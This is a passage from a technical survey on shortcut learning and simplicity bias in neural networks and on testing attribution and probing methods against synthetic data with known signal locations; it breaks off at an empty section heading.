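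Greater depth increased the bias in an experiment where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature. A network without nonlinear functions between its layers was relatively unbiased, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to create a clear bias.

They then drew the same two latent variables as pictures, with a circle for the shortcut and a square for the core feature. Each object's colour shows the value of its variable, and its size takes the place of amplification. ResNet18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even though the circle predicted the label less well. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object in front of them, which may be one reason networks so often use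 the background.

#### The argument from kernels

Hermann and colleagues also looked for a mathematical reason why nonlinear networks differ from linear ones. A very wide network behaves approximately like a kernel method. It predicts a new input's label from the training labels, and a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, determines how much each training input counts. For a two-layer network, this function is simple enough to analyse.

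They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to rescaling each feature. For a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. For a network with ReLU functions, the difference between them has the same sign as

α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c².

The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of α and μ, so amplification can make up for poor predictivity. With a μ of 1.04 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the other feature, amplifying the shortcut by a factor of 1.24 would be enough to make the network more sensitive to it.

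The experiments are better evidence for the bias than the theorem, whose proof relies on several approximations. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic curve, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The proof also assumes that each class forms a very tight cloud. This fits poorly with the definition of predictivity, because both features would predict almost perfectly if the clouds were that tight.

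### Conflicts in photographs

Hermann and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of land and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99, varied the background's, and trained ResNet18 on sets of 1,200 images. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. The accuracy of the best possible classifier would have changed much less.

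This comparison is less exact than the one with synthetic data. The best rule for classifying the pixels is unknown, so the researchers had to assume a classifier that always recognises both the bird and the background. A network trained on only 1,200 images will often be uncertain about the bird, and the background may then be its best evidence. Some of the gap could come from this uncertainty rather than from a preference for backgrounds.

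Changing the images gives more direct evidence. The researchers enlarged the birds, or removed patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or covered it in noise. Each change made the background less available without changing how well it predicted the label, and the networks then classified more of the conflicting images by the bird. A network pretrained on ImageNet also responded to these changes.

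A similar pattern appeared in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with "attractive" as the core feature and "smiling" as the other. It is doubtful that these two features really conflict, because "attractive" is a label based on someone's opinion, and a smile may well have influenced that opinion. A bird's species, by contrast, is a fact about the animal that does not depend on the background.

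### What makes a feature easy to learn

Hermann and colleagues define a feature as more available if networks use it more than its predictivity would justify. It is therefore circular to say that a network relies on a feature because the feature is available, unless availability is measured independently, for example by amplification. Several such measures have been proposed, and they aren't always consistent with each other.

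#### Direction in the input

The number of linear pieces cannot be the whole explanation. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) generated data in which the two classes form circles, one inside the other, on a plane in a high-dimensional space. A plain fully connected network could learn to separate the classes however the plane was oriented, but ResNet18, a much larger network, usually failed when the orientation was random.

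An untrained ResNet18 responds much more strongly to changes in some input directions than in others. Convolution and pooling cause this imbalance, which plain fully connected networks do not have. Training then mostly changes how the network responds along the directions it was already more sensitive to.

Movahedi and colleagues used this to put two features in conflict. One was a linear feature, for which a single flat boundary separates the classes, and the other was the circles, which need a curved boundary. They kept the circles in favoured directions and moved the linear feature into less and less favoured ones. At first ResNet18 used only the linear feature, as the work of Shah and colleagues would predict. It gradually switched to the more complex circles because the linear feature had moved into directions to which the network barely responded. Hermann and colleagues would not have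 seen this effect in their main experiments, because they used fully connected networks, for which all directions are alike.

#### Dependence on a few directions

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity in a way that also works on real data. By their definition, a network has a simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the input, even though the remaining directions are enough to train another accurate classifier. They prove that this happens in very wide networks with one hidden layer, for a broad family of datasets in which one coordinate separates the classes linearly and the others separate them only nonlinearly.

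In an experiment with photographs, researchers used a network trained on ImageNet to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, then trained a small network on those numbers to perform a two-class task. The small network was right 93.1% of the time. When the researchers kept one direction of each input and took everything else from another image, its accuracy was 89.9%. When they replaced only that direction, its accuracy fell to 49.5%.

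Every linear classifier for two classes depends on a single direction, so the important part of the definition is that the other directions also predict the label. One direction in the space of 2,048 learned numbers can combine shape, colour and background, so the experiment doesn't show that the network used only one visual property.

#### Large eigenvalues of the kernel

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyze shortcuts using the neural tangent kernel. The kernel splits whatever the network learns into components called eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. When a very wide network trains on squared error, the remaining error in a component shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is the eigenvalue, η the learning rate and t the training time, so the network learns components with large eigenvalues first. Lim and colleagues argue that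 shortcuts are among these components.

In a linear network, a direction has a large eigenvalue if many examples lie along it, as with a shortcut that occurs in most of the training data, or if its values are large, as with a shortcut that Hermann and colleagues would call amplified. Multiplying a feature by 64 multiplies its eigenvalue by roughly 64², or about 4,000. But the resulting differences in learning speed alone cannot explain Hermann and colleagues' results, because linear networks have the same differences and showed little bias.

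Lim and colleagues therefore also ask which components still matter when training is over. Suppose the data form clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin. In a linear network trained on squared error, the final weight on a cluster's direction has a magnitude of

π / (v + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and v is the average variance within clusters. If v is zero, every cluster gets a weight of 1 regardless of its size. If v is 0.05, a cluster with 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.95 and one with 5% gets 0.5. The spread within clusters is what lets the majority dominate, and Lim and colleagues point out that Hermann and colleagues assumed it away.

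The same analysis counts against an earlier explanation, that the usual loss function keeps pushing examples further from the boundary even after the network classifies them correctly. A strong penalty on large outputs stops this, but in a linear network it leads to the same boundary as squared error, and that boundary still favours the larger clusters.

To test the idea on photographs, the researchers measured how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel's components with the largest eigenvalues. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels aligned more closely than the true labels. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels based on the networks' predictions on test images. The result therefore shows that the kernel is biased toward what the networks learned, and is weaker evidence that it could identify an unknown shortcut in advance. A test with small patches added to handwritten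 digits avoids this problem because the researchers created the shortcut themselves. Larger patches had higher measured availability.

#### The cost of describing a rule

According to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, the preferred feature depends on how much training data there is. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule p, in bits, is

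L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the shortest description of the rule, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the extra cost per example of the rule's imperfect predictions. If recognising the shape of a digit took 5,000 more bits to describe than recognising its colour, but saved 0.25 bits per example, shape would become the cheaper rule at 20,000 examples.

Researchers tested a formula for predicting which features a network will use as its training data grows. They used handwritten digits with three features: the shape, a colour that usually matched the class, and a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. Using the watermark requires memorising the patterns, so the researchers could make this feature more complex by enlarging the bank. As the amount of data grew, the networks changed features in the order that the formula predicted. More data helped when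 it moved a network from colour to shape, but it could also do harm by leading a network to learn watermarks that would be useless in a new setting.

### Parity features

The slab datasets offer only a few levels of difficulty. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) instead uses parity features, which allow finer steps. A parity feature is a string of d bits whose value depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the bits is odd or even. Knowing all but one of the bits in that half gives no information about the feature's value, so a network can't learn the feature piece by piece. The number of possible hidden halves is 70 for 8 bits, 12,870 for 16 and 705,432 for 22, so a longer string is less available. Paren sets predictivity separately by making the label disagree with the parity in a chosen share of examples.

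The study compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks). On a single feature, the transformers did better with unreliable labels, while the perceptrons did better with long strings. With 8,000 examples, both could learn a reliable feature of 16 bits. With 80,000, the perceptrons could learn one of 22 bits. When the number of training steps stayed the same, more data made the transformers less accurate. At 18 bits, their test accuracy was 75.7% with 8,000 examples and 50.1% with 80,000, and they had not fitted the larger training set. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, they reached 100% with 80,000 examples.

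*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers can fail to learn logical functions from noisy data because they favour functions of low sensitivity, meaning functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit flips. This doesn't contradict the finding about unreliable labels, because the noise there affects the input bits, whereas Paren's affects the labels. A parity changes whenever any one of its hidden bits flips, so noisy inputs quickly make it useless as a predictor, and smoother functions become better predictors by comparison. Noisy labels reduce the accuracy of the correct parity without giving smoother functions any advantage.

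Paren then put two parity features in competition. One had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity of 0.5 to 1. With at least 80,000 training examples, both types of network used the better feature in every combination. Neither showed the complete disregard for complex features that Shah and colleagues had found.

A harder test combined one perfectly predictive feature with five weak ones, each right 60% of the time. If the weak features err independently, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both types of network struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits, although either could learn a 16-bit feature when it was the only one. Paren attributes this kind of failure to the attraction of easier features. But the networks could still use a 12-bit strong feature when the weak features had only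 2 bits each. This does not fit Paren's explanation well, because the shortest weak features are the easiest to learn and should have interfered the most. Another possible explanation is that longer weak features add more varying bits, which makes the right ones harder to find. Repeating the experiment with features that predict nothing in place of the weak ones would separate the two explanations.

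Differences between the transformer's and the perceptron's results may not come from architecture alone. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two also differed in learning rate and in their safeguards against memorisation.

### Disagreements about words and about data

Some of these studies appear to contradict each other because they use "shortcut" differently. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* lists three common meanings: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature that does not cause the label, and a feature that tiny changes to the input can overturn. Hermann and colleagues' measure depends on the best possible classifier, which is not part of any of these definitions. In their example, a rule that gives the shortcut a weight of 0.27 has no shortcut bias by this measure. But its accuracy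 falls from 90.7% to 84.1% if the shortcut stops predicting the class, so it relies on a shortcut in the first sense.

The paper's definition compares pairs of inputs that share one feature but differ in the other. A feature is a shortcut relative to another if the network wrongly separates inputs more often when they differ in that feature than when they differ in the other. Any classifier that makes some mistakes but is not always wrong therefore has at least one shortcut, provided a core feature exists. Because the term is so broad, finding a shortcut reveals little about a particular network, and the size of the effect is more informative.

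The disagreement over linear networks is also largely about definitions. Hermann and colleagues call these networks nearly unbiased because they come close to the best rule for the data, while Lim and colleagues call them biased because the majority of examples dominates their output. Yet the weights that Lim and colleagues derive give the lowest squared error a linear network can achieve. Differences in the data also contribute to the disagreement. Each of Hermann and colleagues' classes is a single cloud, and a linear rule is optimal for them. Lim and colleagues include small clusters that contradict the shortcut, which a nonlinear rule might handle better.

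"Simple" also has several meanings. By Shah and colleagues' count of linear pieces, a slab is more complex than a threshold. By Morwani and colleagues' definition, a network that used a single slab coordinate would be as simple as one that used the linear coordinate, since both depend on one direction. Paren expects the measures to agree on most functions that were not constructed to separate them. That may be why earlier work, including a 2020 study of internal representations by Hermann and Lampinen, could describe the preference for simple features in several ways without conflict. The experiment with circles in favoured directions was constructed to separate the measures, and there the number of pieces gave the wrong prediction.

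Shah and colleagues' networks ignored perfectly predictive features in favour of one that was right 95% of the time, while Paren's networks used the more predictive feature once they had enough examples. Paren's two features were of the same kind and similar in length, whereas the threshold in Shah and colleagues' data is much easier to learn than the 7-slab feature. Marty and colleagues' formula suggests that the amount of data could matter too. A network that relies on the noisy linear coordinate has to guess on 10% of examples, which adds one bit for each of them, or 0.1 bits per example on average. With enough examples, these bits should outnumber the extra bits needed to describe the more complex slab rule, and the network should switch to the slabs. Shah and colleagues made sure that their networks had enough data to learn the slabs alone, but by this account networks need more data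 to switch to the slabs when an easier feature is present. Training on much larger samples of the same data would test this prediction.

The training method may also affect which feature a network uses. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* argues that computing each step from the whole training set favours shortcuts, while using small random batches favours core features. Its proof makes the strong assumption that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. In its experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and adding meaningless noise to the images increased it. Shah and colleagues also varied the batch size, but their networks still did not use the slabs. Small batches may therefore help when the two features are close in difficulty, but not when one is far easier.

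## Checking explanations against the known location of the signal

Sweeps and conflict tests work only when a researcher already has a candidate feature to vary. Attribution methods are meant for cases where nobody knows what to look for. They score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the network's output, and the scores form a map. A doctor could check whether the map for a chest X-ray highlights the lung or the chest drain, but this helps only if the map is right. Nobody knows what the right map would be for a real scan, but a researcher who generates synthetic images knows where the class signal is and can check the map against it.

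### What attribution methods compute

Many methods start from the gradient, which measures how quickly the network's output changes when one input value changes slightly. For a weighted sum Σ w_n x_n, multiplying each gradient by its input value gives the terms w_n x_n, which add up to the output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often an all-zero input, to the input, and multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to what they contributed.

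Other methods need only the network's outputs. Occlusion replaces one part of the input with a baseline and records how much the output changes. LIME hides many random combinations of parts and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time.

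These methods can disagree about very simple functions. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs and both are 1. Replacing either one with 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5.

To test an explanation method, researchers plant the class signal at a known place or frequency, train a network, compute the method's maps for new inputs and measure how much of each map falls on the planted signal. If much of it falls elsewhere, the method may be wrong about the network, or it may be correctly showing that the network used something else.

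### Signals at known frequencies

An attribution map over time is hard to read for a sum of sine waves, even when the map is correct. If the phase is fixed and known, the best rule for the two-tone data multiplies each sample by s₁₂(n) − s₅(n), so nearly every sample receives some attribution. The same weights, expressed as a function of frequency, are nonzero only at 5 and 12 cycles.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, therefore place two extra layers in front of a trained network. The first turns the signal into its frequency components and the second turns them back, so the network receives the same numbers as before. An attribution method can then go one step further back, from samples to frequencies. With LRP, the relevance of frequency k is

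R_k = r_k Σ_n cos(2πkn/N − φ_k) R_n / x_n,

where N is the number of samples, r_k and φ_k are the amplitude and phase of the component at frequency k, and R_n is the relevance of sample x_n. The relevances of all frequencies add up to the same total as those of all samples.

Their test signals have 2,560 samples and consist of sine waves with random phases, at frequencies below 60 cycles per window, plus noise. The label depends only on which of the frequencies 5, 16, 32 and 53 are present, which gives 16 possible labels. A fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on a million signals, labelled 99.9% of the test signals correctly when the noise was weak and 99.7% when it was strong.

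This design leaves little doubt that the network used the four frequencies. If the 16 labels are equally common, a network that ignored one of the four would be right at most half the time. The rest of the spectrum could not have helped, because the noise is independent from sample to sample, so the noise at one frequency carries no information about the noise at another.

The correct map is less obvious, because a label depends on the absent frequencies as much as on the present ones. The relevance R_k is proportional to the amplitude r_k, so a missing frequency gets almost no relevance, even though adding it would change the label. A score that requires attribution at all four frequencies will therefore penalise LRP for every signal that lacks one of them.

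*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) uses the same kind of extra layer in a method that groups recurring patterns in a network's internal activity and traces each group back to the input. In one dataset, one class had extra power at 125 to 130 Hz and the other at 170 to 175 Hz. Maps over time showed no recognisable pattern. In the maps over frequency, one group lined up with a single high band, while the other combined the 125 Hz band with frequencies near zero, where both classes contain the same kind of slow background waves. Holzapfel and colleagues take this to mean that the network combines several frequencies, but the test can't distinguish that from an error in their method.

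### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a larger test from tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels and contains a T, an L or both. In most versions the signal model is

x = α × shape + (1 − α) × background,

where α sets the strength of the signal. There are four tasks:

- In LIN, one class has a T near the top left corner and the other has an L near the bottom right. A weighted sum of the pixels can separate them.
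- MULT uses the same positions, but the generator multiplies the background by 1 − α × shape. With a noise background, this changes how widely the pixel values vary and leaves their average alone, so a weighted sum no longer works.
- In RIGID, the generator moves and rotates the T or L at random.
- In XOR, every image contains both shapes. They are both bright or both dark in one class, and one of each in the other.

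Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels have similar values, and photographs from ImageNet. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all of them, and a linear model on LIN, choosing α so that average accuracy was at least 80%. Then they ran 16 attribution methods on test images that all the networks had classified correctly. For comparison, they also scored four maps that do not depend on the network: two edge filters, a random map and the image itself.

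One score, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls on the shape. A map that highlights only part of the shape can still score 1, by design, because a network may need only that part. Another score uses the earth mover's distance, the smallest total distance attribution would have to move to match the shape. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest distance between two pixels, so attribution just outside the shape lowers it less than attribution far away. In LIN and MULT, both possible positions count as correct, because an empty corner is as informative as a filled one.

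No method was best overall. On the linear task, the methods scored about equally well whichever network they explained. On the nonlinear tasks, the scores varied more, and networks with similar accuracy could have very different attribution maps. In RIGID with smoothed noise, the fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional one 100%, yet the methods located the shape much better for the convolutional one. On smoothed backgrounds in RIGID and XOR, a simple edge filter outscored nearly every attribution method.

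An edge filter has no access to the network and so cannot explain it. Its success shows that these scores measure how well a map finds the shape, not how well it describes the network. The RIGID shapes are also unusually easy to find, because Clark and colleagues had to make them stand out strongly to reach the required accuracy. They warn that objects in realistic images are usually much less conspicuous.

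Smoothing the background lowered the scores in most cases. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables.

### Inputs that help without predicting the class

A suppressor variable carries no information about the class by itself but helps by cancelling noise in another input. Suppose that s is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that the network receives

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

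where d is normal noise with mean zero and variance one. A rule that uses only the sign of x₁ is right 84% of the time. A rule that uses only x₂ is right half the time, because d has the same distribution in both classes. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so the two inputs together give the class without error.

The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so a map of gradient sizes gives half of the attribution to x₂, which has no relation to the class. Changing the units can increase that share. If x₂ were d/10 instead of d, the best rule would be x₁ − 10x₂, and the size of the gradient would be ten times as large for x₂ as for x₁.

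Whether this is a mistake depends on what the map is supposed to show. Only x₁ belongs on a map of the inputs that carry class information, but both inputs belong on a map of those the best classifier uses. Fixing x₂ at its average of zero lowers that classifier's accuracy from 100% to 84%, which shows that it uses x₂.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue for the first standard, that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically related to the label. In their example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but a measurement used to detect it, such as a blood marker, has a different normal level in each sex. The best classifier subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, which makes sex a suppressor, a feature that improves the prediction although it is unrelated to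 the label. A doctor who saw sex highlighted on the map might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. Wilming and colleagues tested common methods, including LRP, LIME and SHAP, on linear data with planted suppressors, and found that most could not distinguish suppressors from informative features.

The concern about misreading is reasonable, but the standard would not suit every reader. An auditor checking whether the classifier treats men and women differently needs a map that highlights sex.

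In XAI-TRIS, the pixels around a shape act as suppressors when the background is smooth. A network can use them to estimate how bright the background is underneath the shape and subtract it. The accuracies suggest that this happened. With smoothed noise, the linear model classified every LIN image correctly at α = 0.02, whereas with independent noise it reached only 89.7% even though α was higher, at 0.03. Some of the attribution that Clark and colleagues count as false may therefore correctly describe what the networks do.

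The first standard also needs a more careful definition for nonlinear tasks. In XOR, each shape is bright in half of the images of each class, so no pixel is related to the label on its own. If Wilming and colleagues' criterion applied to one pixel at a time, an ideal XOR map would be empty. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting pixels that the generator ties to the class.

#### A method that removes suppressors

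An older remedy for linear rules replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the rule's output. In the example, the output is s, which has covariance 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the suppressor disappears from the map.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this to nonlinear networks with a method called PatternLocal. It first approximates the network near one input by a weighted sum, as LIME does. It then takes the training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and computes each feature's covariance with the weighted sum's output ỹ:

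a_j = Cov(x_j, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. In a simulated nonlinear problem with one suppressor, LIME and the plain gradient gave the suppressor substantial attribution, and PatternLocal gave it almost none.

Gjølbye and colleagues also derive that the suppressor's score in this problem is exactly zero. But their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving more weight to nearby examples changes those covariances. For x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, with s also a standard normal variable, a bell-shaped weighting of width h gives x₂ a score 1/(1 + h²) times the size of x₁'s. That is 10% for a width of 3 and 50% for a width of 1. A wider neighbourhood shrinks the suppressor's score but makes the explanation less local.

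On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly outscored the other attribution methods in XOR and RIGID, but in RIGID with smoothed noise it did no better than the edge filters. The researchers tuned every method's settings by comparing its maps with the known position of the shape, which nobody could do with real data. PatternLocal also needs training examples that resemble the input and are aligned with it. Medical scans often meet this requirement, but ordinary photographs don't.

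### The blame problem

Suppressors are only one reason a network may use something other than the planted signal. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out that when a map disagrees with the expected answer, we don't know whether the attribution method or the network is at fault. In one benchmark, the generator draws clusters of points and specifies which features matter for each cluster. A network trained on such data separated one cluster from its neighbours by a feature that was not supposed to matter there, so a method that correctly reported this would receive a lower score.

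The images in *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had planted objects in the centre and at the edge. A network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but tests showed that it used only the objects at the edge. A correct map of this network can still score well on importance mass accuracy, which does not penalise a map for omitting planted features. However, the measure does penalise a correct map when the network uses something outside the planted region.

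Holzapfel and colleagues warn that a synthetic test is useful only if researchers can predict with confidence, from how they built the data, what a network will learn. They say this condition is hard to meet even with simpler datasets. They therefore left out tests that plant frequency bands in two-channel signals, because they expected that a network would probably learn local shapes in time instead of the bands.

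Holzapfel and colleagues' results show how hard it is to interpret a mismatch between a map and the planted signal. In signals with a planted square pulse, CENDRe's maps highlighted the corners, whereas those of an older method, ECLAD-ts, covered the whole square. On data with squares in one class and half-circles in the other, CENDRe scored 0.60 on average and ECLAD-ts 0.72. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the network used only part of each shape and that CENDRe's maps reflected this accurately. But their score measures the fraction of a map that lies inside the planted shape, and they chose it partly because it does not penalise partial use of the shape, so a map confined to the corners should not lose any score. Attribution that spilled over the edges of the shapes would explain CENDRe's lower score just as well.

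### Making the planted feature necessary

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to design data on which no network can do well without the planted feature. Correlating the feature perfectly with the label does not ensure this. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. It found that a network trained on these images could classify them accurately from the background alone, the animal alone or both, although the earlier study had assumed that its network used only the background.

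To control which feature a network relies on, researchers first weaken the original image features by randomly changing the labels. Each example keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one, so a network that uses only the original features can be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time. With r = 0.5, those features are useless. The researchers then alter part of the image according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to one class. Any network that clearly beats the limit must be using the alteration. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, the chance of getting 95% right by luck is below one in 10⁴⁰.

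In one study, researchers trained 100 networks on photographs of similar bird species, with an alteration that the networks could use to predict the label. The alteration was a blur, a change in brightness or hue, added noise or a watermark. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five attribution methods consistently achieved this. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%. The methods usually found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence determined the label. Except for SHAP with watermarks, attribution to the altered region did not clearly rise as networks learned to use the alteration during training.

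Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. The network could also get information about an article from attention to the next word, because an earlier layer had already mixed information from neighbouring words. The result shows that a reader can't find the decisive words by looking for high attention.

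The guarantee establishes that the network uses the altered region, but not that it uses nothing else. For example, a network can judge whether part of a photograph is unusually bright by comparing it with the rest. The rest acts as a suppressor, meaning that it is unrelated to the random label but indicates how bright the altered part should be. Attribution outside the altered region may then be correct. Watermarks raise this problem less than changes in brightness, hue or blur, since a network can recognise a watermark by its shape.

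The method also removes much of the original task. With random labels, the network can learn only the artefact, whereas a real network can usually learn from a shortcut or an intended feature. Raising r makes the intended feature somewhat predictive again, but it also makes the expected attribution less definite. For a perfect classifier with r = 0.8, Shapley values guarantee only that the altered region receives at least 70% of the attribution.

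### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues remove the uncertainty about what a network learned by not training it. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. They set its weights by hand so that it detects each colour and counts its pixels. To recognise a particular whole number N, it uses two step functions built from ReLU units:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

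I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x)).

For whole numbers, the first function is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only if x equals N. A pixel matches a colour when its red, green and blue values all match. The network checks this by adding the three results, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU. Every pixel in a coloured patch counts equally, in favour of its own colour and against the others.

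Because the researchers knew the correct answer, they could trace failures to their causes. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP, found the right pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it. LIME's results depended heavily on how another program had divided the image into patches. Integrated gradients and occlusion became much more precise when the researchers changed the baseline from the usual black to the true background, a very dark grey (a value of 20 in each channel) that looks almost black to a person.

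Zhang and colleagues also examined a popular way to evaluate attribution maps without knowing the right answer: delete or insert the highest-scoring pixels first and watch the output. The altered images may look unlike anything in the training data, and this alone may change the output. They simulated this problem by making the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours. They then ranked the attribution methods by each test and by the known answer. For insertion, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 with the normal network and 0.02 with the erratic one. For deletion, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

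This approach doesn't test explanations of a trained network, so a method's success or failure on a hand-built colour counter might not carry over to the networks people use. The design can also put some methods at an unusual disadvantage. Between whole numbers, I_N rises in a straight line to its peak at N and falls again on the other side. Every coloured pixel has a value exactly at such a peak, where the slope changes sign, so the gradient there depends on a convention in the software.

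Akhavan Rahnama prefers a less drastic approach, training a model simple enough to interpret directly. For a logistic regression, the correct attribution of feature m is w_m x_m, its weight times its value. Because this answer comes from the trained model, a map that differs from it shows an error in the attribution method. Akhavan Rahnama accepts that a method that is accurate on such models may not be accurate on the complex networks it was designed to explain.

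### Computing the answer from the trained model

Researchers can also keep the trained network and measure what it uses. In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, defined the true importance of a part S of the input as

g = f(x) − f(x without S),

where f is the network's output. This works even if the network is inaccurate or relies on a shortcut. Photographs make such removals difficult, because something has to fill the gap, but a generator can redraw the input without the part. The framework builds on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not unfamiliar to the network.

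Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to black-and-white silhouettes, time series that trace the outline of a bird, and tables of numbers. They compared nine explanation methods using a similarity score that is 1 when an importance map matches the true importances exactly. The best score was 0.38 on silhouettes and 0.52 on time series. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity (0.29) but was by far the best at ranking relevant pixels above others, so the choice of score can greatly change how the methods rank.

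On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, ahead of the rule-based method LORE (0.78), integrated gradients (0.64) and LIME (0.56). The definition of importance explains much of this lead. The three features took values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and "removing" a feature meant lowering it by one step. This changes the output by approximately 0.01 times the gradient, so the gradient method was almost certain to score highest. Integrated gradients instead measures the effect of moving from a baseline of zero to the actual value.

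The measured importance of a part therefore still depends on the chosen intervention. Removing one part at a time also misses redundancy, as in Wang and colleagues' ranking of frequencies. If the network can recognise a bird from either the beak or the tail alone, both get an importance of zero.

How suppressors are scored also depends on the choice of intervention. For example, the rule x₁ − x₂ gives an output of 1 on an input with s = 1 and d = 3, where x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 4, so x₂ gets an importance of −3, while x₁ gets 4 by the same method. A map with these values would be exactly right under this definition, but nearly half of its attribution would be a false positive if only features that carry class information should count.

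## Reading the generator's variables from a network's internal activity

An attribution map covers only the input, so it cannot show whether a network has computed frequency, which depends on samples spread across the whole window. A researcher can use a probe to look for a representation of frequency in the network's internal activity.

### How a probe works

Probing has four steps:

- Run generated inputs through the trained network without changing its weights, and record the activations of one layer (the numbers its units produce).
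- Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts a latent variable from these activations. The generator has saved the true value for every input.
- Measure how well the model predicts the variable on newly generated inputs.
- Repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw inputs.

The probe has to be simple because the input already contains all the information about the latent variable that the network could extract. A deep network used as a probe could compute frequency from the raw samples, so its success would not be evidence about the network under study.

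In the two-tone data, a linear readout of the raw samples can recover phase, the nuisance factor, but not frequency, the class. The generator produces every wave and its upside-down copy equally often, so each of the 100 samples averages zero in both classes. A logistic regression on the samples therefore predicts frequency no better than chance. For a wave of frequency f, amplitude a and phase φ, the sum Σ x_n sin(2πfn/100) equals 50a cos φ plus noise. Adding the sums for f = 5 and f = 12 gives a single weighted sum of the samples that tracks cos φ at either frequency. At amplitude 1, it explains 93% of the variance in cos φ.

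If a probe of a late layer can read frequency but not phase, this suggests that the network has computed something like the power at each frequency, which does not depend on phase. Readable frequency alone would be weaker evidence, because even in an untrained network, a ReLU unit with random weights has a higher average activation for one frequency than for the other, and a probe can combine many such small differences. Unreadable phase is ambiguous too, because the network may have stored phase in a form that the probe's weighted sum cannot extract. Readable phase would not be a fault, because activations can contain phase information that hardly affects the network's answers, as in a network that compares the input with stored waves at 16 phases.

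### Before and after training

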